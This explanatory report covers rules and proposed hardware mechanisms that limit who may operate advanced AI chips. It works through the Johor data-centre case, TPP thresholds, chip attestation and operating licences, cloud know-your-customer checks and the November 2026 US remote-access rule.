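# Standards that limit who may operate AI hardware, and in which configurations

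## What does it mean to limit who may operate AI hardware?

AI models run on specialised processors, and governments, sellers and cloud companies limit which organisations may have them, in which countries, or how many may be grouped together. Most of the limits in force today are laws, chiefly United States export controls, or clauses in sales and rental contracts. Engineers and policy researchers have also proposed building limits into the chips, so that a machine will not work for someone who lacks permission. Interest in such limits has grown since October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

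### One data centre, several companies

In November 2026 the New York Times reported on a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, owned by the Malaysian utility YTL Power. Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, reportedly operated Nvidia chips there for the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). US rules barred Alibaba from buying such chips for itself. The newspaper's sources said Alibaba promised to become a customer, Megaspeed used the promise to raise money and buy chips, and a company such as YTL housed them, according to *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, from the technology site Lowyat.NET. Alibaba and its customers then reached the machines over fibre-optic cable through Singapore.

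YTL called reports that it had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue". It said it lawfully supplied its customers with space, power, cooling and connectivity. A landlord can truthfully say that it transferred no chips even if a tenant rents out the computing power of chips in its building, so the denial and the reports conflict less than they seem to.

Four roles are in play. The owner has title to the chips. The host provides the building, the electricity and the network connection. The operator runs the machines day to day: its staff hold the administrator passwords, update the software, replace failed parts and decide which customers get time. The user sends work to the machines, usually from far away. If the reports are right, YTL was the host, Speedmatrix was both owner and operator, and Alibaba was the user. (Officials and journalists often say "data centre operator"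 for the company that runs the building, which in Johor would mean YTL. Here the operator is always the organisation that runs the machines.)

Even who counts as the hardware's owner can be unclear. In June 2024, Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment to Apex, an Alibaba-owned company in Singapore, according to corporate records cited in The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). Apex has a claim on the machines if Speedmatrix fails to meet certain obligations. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes internal Megaspeed records, reviewed by Reuters, that list refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 more. The records also list a Speedmatrix order for 2,248 servers and an Apex agreement for 2,248 computing modules. The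 matching number suggests that Speedmatrix ordered those servers for Alibaba's use, but Reuters could not establish which deals went through or who used all the equipment.

A rule that covers only one of these roles leaves the others open.

| Where the limit falls | Example of a rule | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | No Chinese company may buy these chips | A Chinese company rents time on chips that a Malaysian company bought |
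| Location | These chips may not enter China | The chips stay in Malaysia and only data travels |
| Host | No data centre may house a blacklisted company's machines | A tenant with a clean record serves customers whom the landlord never meets |
| Operator | This company may not run these chips | A newly registered company takes over the same racks |
| User | No Chinese company may use these chips remotely | A foreign customer resells the computing power |

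From October 2023, US rules barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), they did not expressly mention selling the chips' computing power as a service. The Chinese company ByteDance rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia from a cloud company, Aolani, which told reporters that its customers neither own the chips nor have claims over them. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* also quotes Nvidia as saying the rules allowed such clouds "by design". A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts large rentals of this kind.

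Malaysian law had a similar gap. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required permits to move high-performance US chips out of or through the country, but the rule does not cover chips that stay. Asked about Speedmatrix on 12 November, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, could not see which law would apply if the company had bought the chips for use in local data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The government also could not simply ask the landlords who was using the chips. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that companies that supply only the premises may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power, and that confidentiality agreements bind most of them.

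### Limits on an entity and limits on a configuration

On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four related companies on its Entity List, a public list of organisations that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. Malaysia's investment agency then moved to advise data centres not to house or serve them. These limits apply to the companies themselves, regardless of how many chips they want or what they would do with them.

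A limit on configuration restricts how a company may set up and use its AI chips. It may cap how many chips the company links together, allow only slow links between them, or permit only certain kinds of work. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic AI uses, which is mostly the multiplication of large tables of numbers. Training a large model on one chip would take far too long, so companies connect thousands of them into a cluster. Each chip does part of the calculation, exchanges partial results with the others, and repeats this step many times. The links that carry this traffic are called the interconnect. If they are slow, chips sit idle while they wait for data. A cap on the number of chips with fast links therefore makes it much harder to train the largest models but has little effect on work that fits on a few chips.

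The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a cap on how many chips can communicate with each other at high speed in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). The exporter could change the cap later.

An entity limit depends on knowing who somebody is, and people willing to break the law can cheaply take on a new identity. CNAS estimates that setting up a shell company takes hours or days and a few thousand dollars, while investigators can need years to expose one and add it to the list. In one case it cites, involving 2,400 chips, a smuggler created a company in Malaysia, ordered through a reseller, installed the chips in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Entity limits also don't restrict how a permitted company uses its chips.

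A configuration limit built into the hardware works without identifying the operator, so it would bind buyers of smuggled chips as well as legal buyers. But as chips and training methods improve, the hardware needed for a given capability shrinks each year, and a cap that stops a dangerous project today may not stop the same project in three years. CNAS therefore wants the cap to be adjustable. A company can also get around the cap by splitting its work between two permitted clusters and connecting them.

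Real rules combine the two kinds of limit. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November 2026 rule applies to data centres that serve companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries, but only where their access totals more than 12 million units of processing performance, at one site or across linked sites.

The unit is total processing performance, or TPP, and US rules use it to decide which chips to control. In its simplest form:

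TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, so multiplying speed by bit length makes chip speeds at different precisions comparable. The formula in the regulation is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. The 2 is there because each step consists of one multiplication and one addition.

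Nvidia's H100, the chip that most comparisons use, performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate steps per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 16,000. With 8-bit numbers, the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the TPP is the same. With 32-bit numbers, the result is only about 2,100, but the regulation uses the highest value. Nvidia often quotes speeds twice as high in its brochures, assuming that the chip can skip many zeros, but the regulation does not count that gain. The 12 million threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s.

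Total processing performance (TPP) measures one chip's arithmetic and leaves out its memory and its links to other chips. Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, had the same TPP but slower links, and the original 2022 limits allowed its export. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the limits in October 2023 after learning that some unrestricted chips could train AI models nearly as well as restricted ones, according to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

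### How a chip can identify itself

Any limit that relies on the hardware needs a way to tell chips apart and to know what software each one is running. The tools for this come from ordinary computer security.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls basic functions such as clock speed and links. Anyone who can replace the firmware can usually remove the limits it imposes, so manufacturers protect it with digital signatures. The manufacturer holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a short code, the signature, from the firmware file. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits the file, and the check fails if even one bit of the file has changed. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key.

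In secure boot, a small program that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the silicon starts at power-on and checks the signature on the first piece of firmware before running it. That firmware checks the next piece, and so on. The chip stops if any check fails. Operators who own the machine may therefore still be unable to load firmware of their own. An operating licence, a signed permission that a chip needs in order to run, uses the same kind of check.

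A device key is a private key that belongs to one chip. The manufacturer creates it in the factory, inside the chip, and signs a certificate for the matching public key, which amounts to a statement that this key sits in a genuine chip with a given serial number. With a device key a chip can perform attestation, which is a signed statement about its own identity and software:

1. The checking party sends the chip a fresh random number.
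2. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of its firmware and settings.
3. It signs the fingerprint together with the random number, using its device key.
4. The checking party verifies the signature and the certificate, and compares the fingerprint with the one that approved firmware should give.

The random number prevents anybody from replaying an old answer. A correct reply shows that a particular chip is running particular firmware now, but not which company operates the chip. The device key belongs to the chip, so linking a serial number to Speedmatrix or anyone else depends on sales records, contracts and inspections, which can be wrong or forged.

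Much of the technology for these limits already exists in commercial products. CNAS notes that Google remotely checks whether chips in its data centres have been compromised, and that some chip companies sell licences that let them disable certain features remotely. Manufacturers generally did not design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware, such as a smuggler's customer.

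### What counts as a standard

"Standard" here covers four kinds of thing, which bind different people. A law, such as an export control, binds anyone the government can punish. A technical specification, such as a common format for attestation, binds nobody until a law or a large buyer requires it. CNAS suggests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology develop specifications for AI hardware security with industry and international standards bodies. A contract term binds the parties that signed. For example, Alibaba told Mozur and Satariano that its cloud agreement forbids military use (*How Nvidia chips came within reach of Chinese military despite restrictions*). A product's design, such as secure boot, binds whoever holds the chip, including thieves and people in countries that reject the law behind it. It stops binding them if someone breaks the protection.

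These forms are often combined. BIS can make a contract term a condition of an export licence. It did so in January 2026, when it published a rule in the Federal Register that made the buyer's screening of remote users a condition for certain chip sales to China.

### Why people want limits, and how much gets past them

The official reasons are mainly military. BIS argues that large AI models can improve the design of weapons of mass destruction and autonomous weapons and speed up military planning, and that China needs advanced chips to build such models. The Johor case shows how hard it is to check whether a particular set of machines is used for military purposes. Alibaba co-founded Zhejiang Lab, a research institute with ties to China's military, but Mozur and Satariano could not determine whether chips that Megaspeed supplied were ever used for the lab. Alibaba says any suggestion that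 it provides services to the military is groundless.

Limits on who may operate a chip can also deter theft, because a stolen chip that will not start is worth little. The same security features can help AI companies protect their models from thieves. Some people want limits to prevent dangerous training runs, whoever carries them out. In October 2023 BIS asked industry for hardware that could limit the training of large models with "capabilities of concern", and offered to consider lighter export rules for chips that had it. CNAS argues against blanket controls, partly on security grounds, because they burden many harmless customers and push foreign companies to design American parts out of their products, which weakens later controls.

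Chips also physically reach China through smuggling. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported in late November that two Chinese firms had installed chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100's, in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the best public estimate of the total. Its median estimate, published in April 2026, is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, measured on 8-bit arithmetic.) The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

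Epoch AI's figure blends two estimates, with more weight on the export-side one. That estimate starts with the chips that indictments and journalists described as diverted or missing in 2024 and 2025, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total for allegations that may be false or overstated, then raised it on the assumption that only about a quarter of diversion comes to light, which gave a median of about 530,000. The China-side estimate multiplies the number of grey-market sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the chips that each might sell in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass such sellers, which gave about 700,000.

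The estimate depends mostly on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI based that rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and says the evidence cannot settle whether the true rate is nearer 10% or 80%. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and Megaspeed, also account for roughly nine-tenths of the computing power in the list of cases. The Megaspeed entry is based on an inventory gap. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Some of the missing 50,000 may never have gone to China. Still, the two methods give overlapping estimates, and an earlier estimate of 452,000 through 2025, by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, is well within Epoch AI's range. A total of several hundred thousand seems a fair estimate, but how many hundred thousand is very uncertain.

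The estimate leaves out rented computing power, so the 660,000 does not include any chips Alibaba used that stayed in Johor. This omitted category may be large. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*, a directory entry updated in October 2026, describes another data centre in Johor with an estimated 584,000 H100-equivalents and lists the owner of the chips as unknown.

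## What choices does the designer of such a limit have to make?

Suppose a government lets a hospital group use up to 64 AI chips, but only to run models that are already trained, for example to look for tumours on scans. The group may not use the chips for training, which changes the model itself. Even for a rule this short, the drafter has six choices to make.

| Choice | Options | What depends on it |
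|---|---|---|
| What to test | Who the operator is, where the chips are, how many there are, what work they do, for how long | How easily an outsider can check the answer |
| Where to test it | At the sale, at the building, at the cloud account, in server software, in firmware, in the silicon | How hard the test is to evade, and how long it takes to build |
| What follows a failed test | A record, a report, slower chips, a full stop | Whether a mistaken result is a nuisance or an emergency |
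| What a chip does when it cannot reach the checker | Keeps running, runs for a set time, stops | Whether unplugging a cable defeats the limit |
| How permission ends | The seller goes to court, the provider closes the account, the authoriser declines to renew a licence | How long a barred operator keeps its computing power |
| Which chips the limit covers | New ones, ones that change hands, all of them | Whether the limit matters now or in several years |

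The authoriser is the party that holds the signing keys and issues operating licences.

### What to test

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sort checks into three kinds. End-location verification checks whether chips are still in an authorised place. End-user verification checks whether the organisation that buys or uses them is legitimate. End-use verification checks whether anyone is using the computing power for a prohibited purpose. In the hospital rule, "hospital group" restricts the end user and "running models only" restricts the end use. The cap of 64 fits these categories less neatly, though Avellar and Grunewald treat limits on how much computing power a cloud company may supply as a form of end use.

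Avellar and Grunewald describe ten methods that BIS, exporters or independent auditors could put into practice within about a year. They give three of the six methods for checking location their top rating for effectiveness: visiting the building, timing a chip's replies to known servers, and ordering the owner to send a particular chip to a US embassy within a day or two. They rate both methods for checking users as medium. These are know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a supplier establishes who a customer is and who owns or controls it, and audits of those checks. Of the two methods for checking use, they rate one low and the other medium. They rated the methods by judgement, without trials, but it is plausible that location is the easiest to check and that use, which is usually what worries governments, is the hardest. A chip can be in only one place, whereas a company can hide its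 owner, and the purpose a chip is used for leaves little trace outside the machine.

Designers therefore limit a quantity instead, either capacity or total work. A cap on capacity limits how many chips somebody has at one time, so the hospital could run its 64 chips day and night for years. A cap on total work would let it use 640 chips for a tenth of the time. A cloud provider measures total work by multiplying each chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the number of seconds and the number of chips.

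The US rule of November 2026 has a use test as well as a headquarters test and a capacity threshold. The National Law Review notes that the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a website shows. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga argues for conditions of this general sort instead of restricting sales to dozens of countries.

### Where to test it, and what happens next

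The designer has to choose who or what will check compliance. A seller can check a condition once, from documents, before shipping the chips. An inspector can visit the building and count them. A cloud provider can check continuously, because every job goes through the customer's account. Software on the server can also check continuously on machines the customer owns, but the operator's staff can remove it because they hold the administrator passwords. Firmware is harder to replace, since the chip checks the manufacturer's signature at start-up. Circuits in the silicon are the hardest to change, even for the manufacturer, which may have to replace the chip if somebody finds a flaw.

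The mildest response to a failed test is an entry in a log. Avellar and Grunewald's ten methods only cover detection, so somebody at BIS still has to investigate and act. Chips could also respond on their own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND that cuts a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. For the hospital, that would be nearly the same as a stop, because a scan analysis that took two seconds would take more than three minutes.

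A limit that triggers a harsher response needs a more accurate test. If a test wrongly fails one hospital in fifty, a log entry does no damage and a phone call can clear up the error, but an automatic stop would close a radiology department that had broken no rule.

The designer must also decide what a chip does when it cannot reach the authoriser. If it keeps running, a smuggler can defeat the limit by pulling out the network cable. Barnett (2026) therefore argues in *The Closing Window* that chips should have to prove their location in order to work. But if the chip stops at once, a fault at the authoriser's end also stops a hospital's chips. A grace period is a compromise. If an operating licence lasts 30 days and renews every night, the hospital can lose contact for up to 30 days without harm, but a thief who unplugs the chip can also use it for that long. A shorter licence would reduce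 the time available to both.

Ending permission under a contract is slow, because the seller has to send a letter and perhaps sue, and the chips stay where they are in the meantime. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) treats this as the main difference between selling and renting, since no government can call back an exported chip but a provider can shut off cloud access at any stage. Operating licences would give the authoriser some of a cloud provider's control over sold chips, because it could decline to renew a licence. The licences would also give the authoriser's government power over every foreign hospital that depends on the chips. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disabling, ahead of any technical one. Some researchers have proposed requiring several countries to agree before anyone disables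 a chip, but nobody has worked out a detailed design.

A law can cover chips that are already installed. Under the November rule, a foreign data centre needs authorisation if it starts using its existing chips for restricted customers. A data centre that already served such customers has 90 days from 19 November 2026 to get a licence. Those that miss the deadline face future export restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

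Designers mostly cannot apply hardware limits to chips already in use. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that manufacturers can add licensing or location mechanisms to these chips only if they already have suitable firmware, so the other chips stay outside the limit for as long as they remain useful. The Chip Security Act, a US bill on location verification, had a similar gap when introduced in May 2025. The text quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* requires a location mechanism before a chip is "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred", which leaves out chips that stay where they are. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill, with few changes, to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed.

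### Which of these tools exist

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed proposals for hardware-level governance published between 2022 and 2026 and, after merging the overlapping ones, identified 20 mechanisms, of which seven are for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari rated each on a four-step scale adapted from the readiness levels that engineers use for new technology. Mechanisms on the top step have production systems or working prototypes, and those on the second need only engineering. The third step is for plausible ideas with no working prototype, and the fourth is for bare concepts. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Some mechanisms appear on two steps because they have an easy version and a hard one.

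| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records; sorting jobs by type; power monitoring; analysis of trade data | Physical inspection | Closing cloud accounts; export controls; reporting duties for large training runs |
| Near-term | KYC checks by cloud providers; location tracking by software; a chip registry; job sorting that resists disguise | Attestation with today's commercial security features | Limits on cluster size through outside equipment; full controls on chipmaking supplies |
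| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip | Proof of what a chip ran; proof of how a developer trained a model; claims signed by a tamper-proof unit; attestation that withstands a state attacker | Off-switches in the silicon; remote disabling; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | None | Training runs that start only when several parties sign | Link limits built into chips |

Six of the seven monitoring mechanisms are deployable or close to it. The enforcement mechanisms that work today are administrative, such as closing an account or denying an export, while those that would act inside a chip are still at the research or concept stage. Ansari concludes that a government can regulate companies at home with tools it already has, but that a treaty between rivals would need the least mature ones. He thinks lawmakers should fund the research before they write rules that assume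 its success.

One reviewer assigned these ratings based on published work, and "deployable" does not mean effective. Export controls are on the top step, yet smugglers have taken several hundred thousand chips past them. KYC checks are easy for a single provider to run, but they are only on the second step because it is hard to stop a refused customer from going to another provider.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) was more hopeful about licences, suggesting that manufacturers could soon add an early version to exported chips through a firmware update. CNAS and Ansari disagree less than this suggests, because CNAS offered the update as an extra precaution for sales to risky places, whereas Ansari's research rating is for locks that can withstand a determined attacker. CNAS estimated that the work on hardened security would take 18 months to four years.

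### Renting computing power instead of selling chips

A designer can also avoid most of these choices by not allowing sales to small buyers. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and promote cloud access instead. The chips would then stay in a small number of large data centres that governments can find. Barnett wants governments to be able to restrain AI development later, which becomes harder with every chip that goes to an unknown location.

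Small sites are very hard to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites can reliably detect only facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. By the same ratio, the hospital's 64 chips would draw about 64 kilowatts, too little for a satellite to pick out the building. A thousand such buyers would hold 64,000 chips, which is within the range that Barnett gives for training a leading model, if somebody could collect or connect them. Paper trails are also incomplete. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and the rest belong to a mix of Chinese buyers, smaller firms and unknown owners.

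The case for renting depends on the provider being honest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for organisations that cannot import chips, and in Johor the company under suspicion was the provider. With renting, regulators have to trust a few dozen suppliers rather than thousands of small buyers, which is an improvement only where they can inspect the suppliers.

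Buyers' costs depend on how busy the machines are. *AquiLLM* (2026), a study of AI research assistants, lists September 2026 prices for one H100 of about $2 to $3.50 an hour at specialist clouds and $7 to $11 at the largest ones. Renting 64 H100s around the clock for a year would cost $1.1 million to $2 million at a specialist and $3.9 million to $6.2 million at a large provider, though long contracts usually lower the price. Owning is cheaper for buyers with steady, heavy workloads. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) found that a $2,000 graphics card running a small model paid for itself within three months when it replaced a paid service.

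Buyers with occasional work are better off renting by the hour. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), the four chips that run one programmer's AI assistant cost $10,752 when reserved for that person and $2,560 when shared. A hospital that reads most of its scans in the daytime falls between these cases.

Renting hardware has drawbacks besides its price. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who do not program, lists unconstrained access among the advantages of local hardware, which renters give up. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) warn in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that private provision can strengthen the largest cloud companies. This gives those companies' home countries more influence and may make other countries more vulnerable.

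A designer can seek to move chips into monitored or large facilities without changing who owns them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let owners keep their chips and use them for permitted work, but would require them to house the chips in monitored facilities. Instead of requiring the move, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes tax breaks or help with infrastructure for universities and small companies that move their chips into large data centres. A hospital that accepted would still own its machines and would save on cooling and guards, but it would depend on a network connection to use them.

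### The hospital rule in four versions

The rule's cap on chips and its restriction to running models prevent different things. At full speed on 16-bit numbers, the hospital's 64 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10^16 operations a second. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which would take these chips five years. The cap alone therefore rules out training the largest models, but not fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model for a new purpose. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original operations, according to Ansari, and the 64 chips could perform 1% of 10^25 operations in 18 days. So "running models only" is in practice mostly a ban on fine-tuning. Hospitals have good reasons to fine-tune, for example to adapt a model to their own scanners, so this restriction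 burdens even honest operators.

If the limit is a contract, the seller delivers 64 chips and the hospital group promises to buy no more and to train no models. Before signing, the seller or an auditor compares the declared use with registry filings and annual reports. This catches obvious lies, such as a newly registered "hospital" with no patients, and it catches a second order to the same seller. It misses an order that a subsidiary places elsewhere, and it misses all training, because nobody outside the group inspects the machines.

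Inspections would help with the count, but they can be fooled. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that men linked to Supermicro showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines work. One large advantage of the contract for patients is that no mistake by the seller or the regulator can switch anything off.

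If the hospital rents, the provider sets a quota of 64 chips on its account, and a 65th won't start. The provider can also look for training. Ansari cites software that recognised it with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. But if the software were wrong 5% of the time on every kind of job, and one job in a thousand were forbidden training, the provider would get about 50 false alarms for each real case. It would therefore have to ask the customer before closing an account. No one has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work. The quota also covers only one provider, so the hospital could open a second account with a competitor. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers would have to share information to catch this, as banks do against fraud.

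In the firmware version, the hospital owns its machines and the authoriser issues operating licences for 64 serial numbers. A smuggled 65th chip has no licence and runs very slowly, as does a stolen chip once its licence expires. Firmware could also confine fast links to the 64 approved chips, although no manufacturer has built that restriction. Neither measure stops fine-tuning, because the approved chips have all the speed and links it requires. Because the licences are tied to serial numbers, they also keep working if the hospital group secretly lets another company operate the machines, which a contract can at least forbid.

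Only a limit built into the hardware could check what a hospital uses its own machines for without trusting its staff. The leading design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a tamper-proof unit that would monitor every instruction and all the data going to and from the AI chip. It could count operations and, in principle, sign a statement that the chips had done no training. It would not detect a change of operator or cover chips made before it existed.

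That last gap would be long. Nobody has manufactured a flexHEG, tested one against physical attack, or published how much it would slow the chip down. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

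## How do current rules decide which organisations may use advanced chips?

No chip on sale can check who operates it, so governments decide through paperwork who may use a machine before it ships, and attach conditions to its use. They did the same with supercomputers during the Cold War. In the late 1980s the United States refused to sell India a Cray X-MP/24 because officials feared that it could serve weapons research. It then let India buy a less powerful configuration, the X-MP/14, for monsoon forecasting, and India accepted security conditions on who could use it and for what.

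### Approving the operator in advance

A seller normally needs a US export licence to send advanced chips to a restricted destination. In October 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the Data Center Validated End User programme for data centres abroad. BIS would vet an operator once, and sellers could then ship to it without applying for a licence each time. Operators in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could not apply.

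According to the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), applicants had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers, details of any dealings with blacklisted organisations, their rules on which employees could enter the building or log in, and a plan showing how much computing power each kind of work would need. The applicant's government also had to assure Washington that the technology would be safe and securely used. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments then assessed the application.

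An approved operator had to admit US inspectors and report twice a year on its inventory, its customers and how they used the computing power. It could move chips only between its own approved sites, and BIS could forbid it from supplying computing power above set thresholds to organisations of concern. If the company running the chips in Johor had needed this approval, BIS would have had a customer list to check. The approval was burdensome, though, because a small cloud company would have needed its own government to negotiate for it and would have had to show its customer list to a foreign government.

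The Biden administration built the programme into a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, days before leaving office. BIS published this system, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It sorted countries into tiers and created a company-wide form of the approval. If a company from one of the most trusted countries held this approval, it could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside those countries.

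BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rescission also ended the Data Center Validated End User programme, although an older and more general version of the programme remains. Advance approval for AI data centres survives mainly in the United Arab Emirates, where sales that involve only preapproved companies need no licence.

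### The November 2026 rule

The rule now in force, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), depends on how much computing power a data centre supplies to companies from certain countries. Its main provision, the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to export covered chips or servers, re-export them between foreign countries, or transfer them within one. The requirement applies if the company sending them knows that they are going to a data centre that gives companies from those countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. The usual licence exceptions do not apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

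The rules cover companies headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The 22 include China (with Hong Kong), Russia and Iran. Coverage therefore depends more on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered than on where its staff work. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba is covered, but a German carmaker's branch office in Shanghai appears not to be, even though its engineers would be using the chips from inside China.

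To find how many chips cross the threshold, divide 12,000,000 by the TPP of one chip and round up. The National Law Review did this for several Nvidia products:

| Product | TPP of each | Number that crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 (a faster Blackwell) | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 rack, with 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

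The BIS threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is equivalent to about 758 H100s, a small cluster by the standards of AI companies. At 16-bit precision, that is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. At full speed, the cluster would take about five months to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, so it would more likely take most of a year. Barnett's range would allow 64,000 chips for a leading model, more than 80 times as many. The BIS threshold is therefore low enough to cover companies that are nowhere near the frontier. A cluster of this size could also be hidden, because by Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio it would draw about three-quarters of a megawatt, far below the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably find a data centre.

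The Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold. The two are not directly comparable, because the allowance would have counted shipments, while the threshold counts the computing power that restricted companies can access, regardless of when the chips arrived.

Total processing performance (TPP) measures speed, so section 744.24 caps computing capacity rather than total computation. On a plain reading, a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for one day puts its provider over the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year does not, although it gets about 255 times as much computing.

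### What happens after the chips arrive

BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company buys 1,000 H100s to serve local banks and later wants to rent 800 of them to a Chinese company. It must first get a licence, even though the chips stay where they are. The duty falls on whoever holds the equipment, even if someone else imported it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that there is no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad.

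Section 744.24 leaves a large gap because it does not apply to chips installed in the United States, which have not been exported. Under this rule alone, a Chinese company could rent a thousand H100s in Virginia.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), BIS also counts computing power that a customer from an unrestricted country uses to train models for a Chinese company, or merely to provide models to one. Read literally, if a French company ran a chatbot on 800 rented H100s in Malaysia and sold it mainly to firms in Shenzhen, its cloud provider could need a licence, even if no Chinese company logged in to the machines.

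Sellers therefore have to find out about their customers' customers. BIS expects a chip seller to obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether they look for direct or indirect ownership or control from the restricted countries. If the data centre can't or won't give enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Companies like the Johor landlords used to avoid awkward questions by citing confidentiality agreements, but withholding information can now stop a delivery.

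The seller depends on what the data centre chooses to disclose. An operator that avoids questions raises a red flag, but one that lies and supplies a complete, plausible file may not. The duty probably works best on companies that want to comply but have not been asking questions, and it adds much less where the operator is part of the deception.

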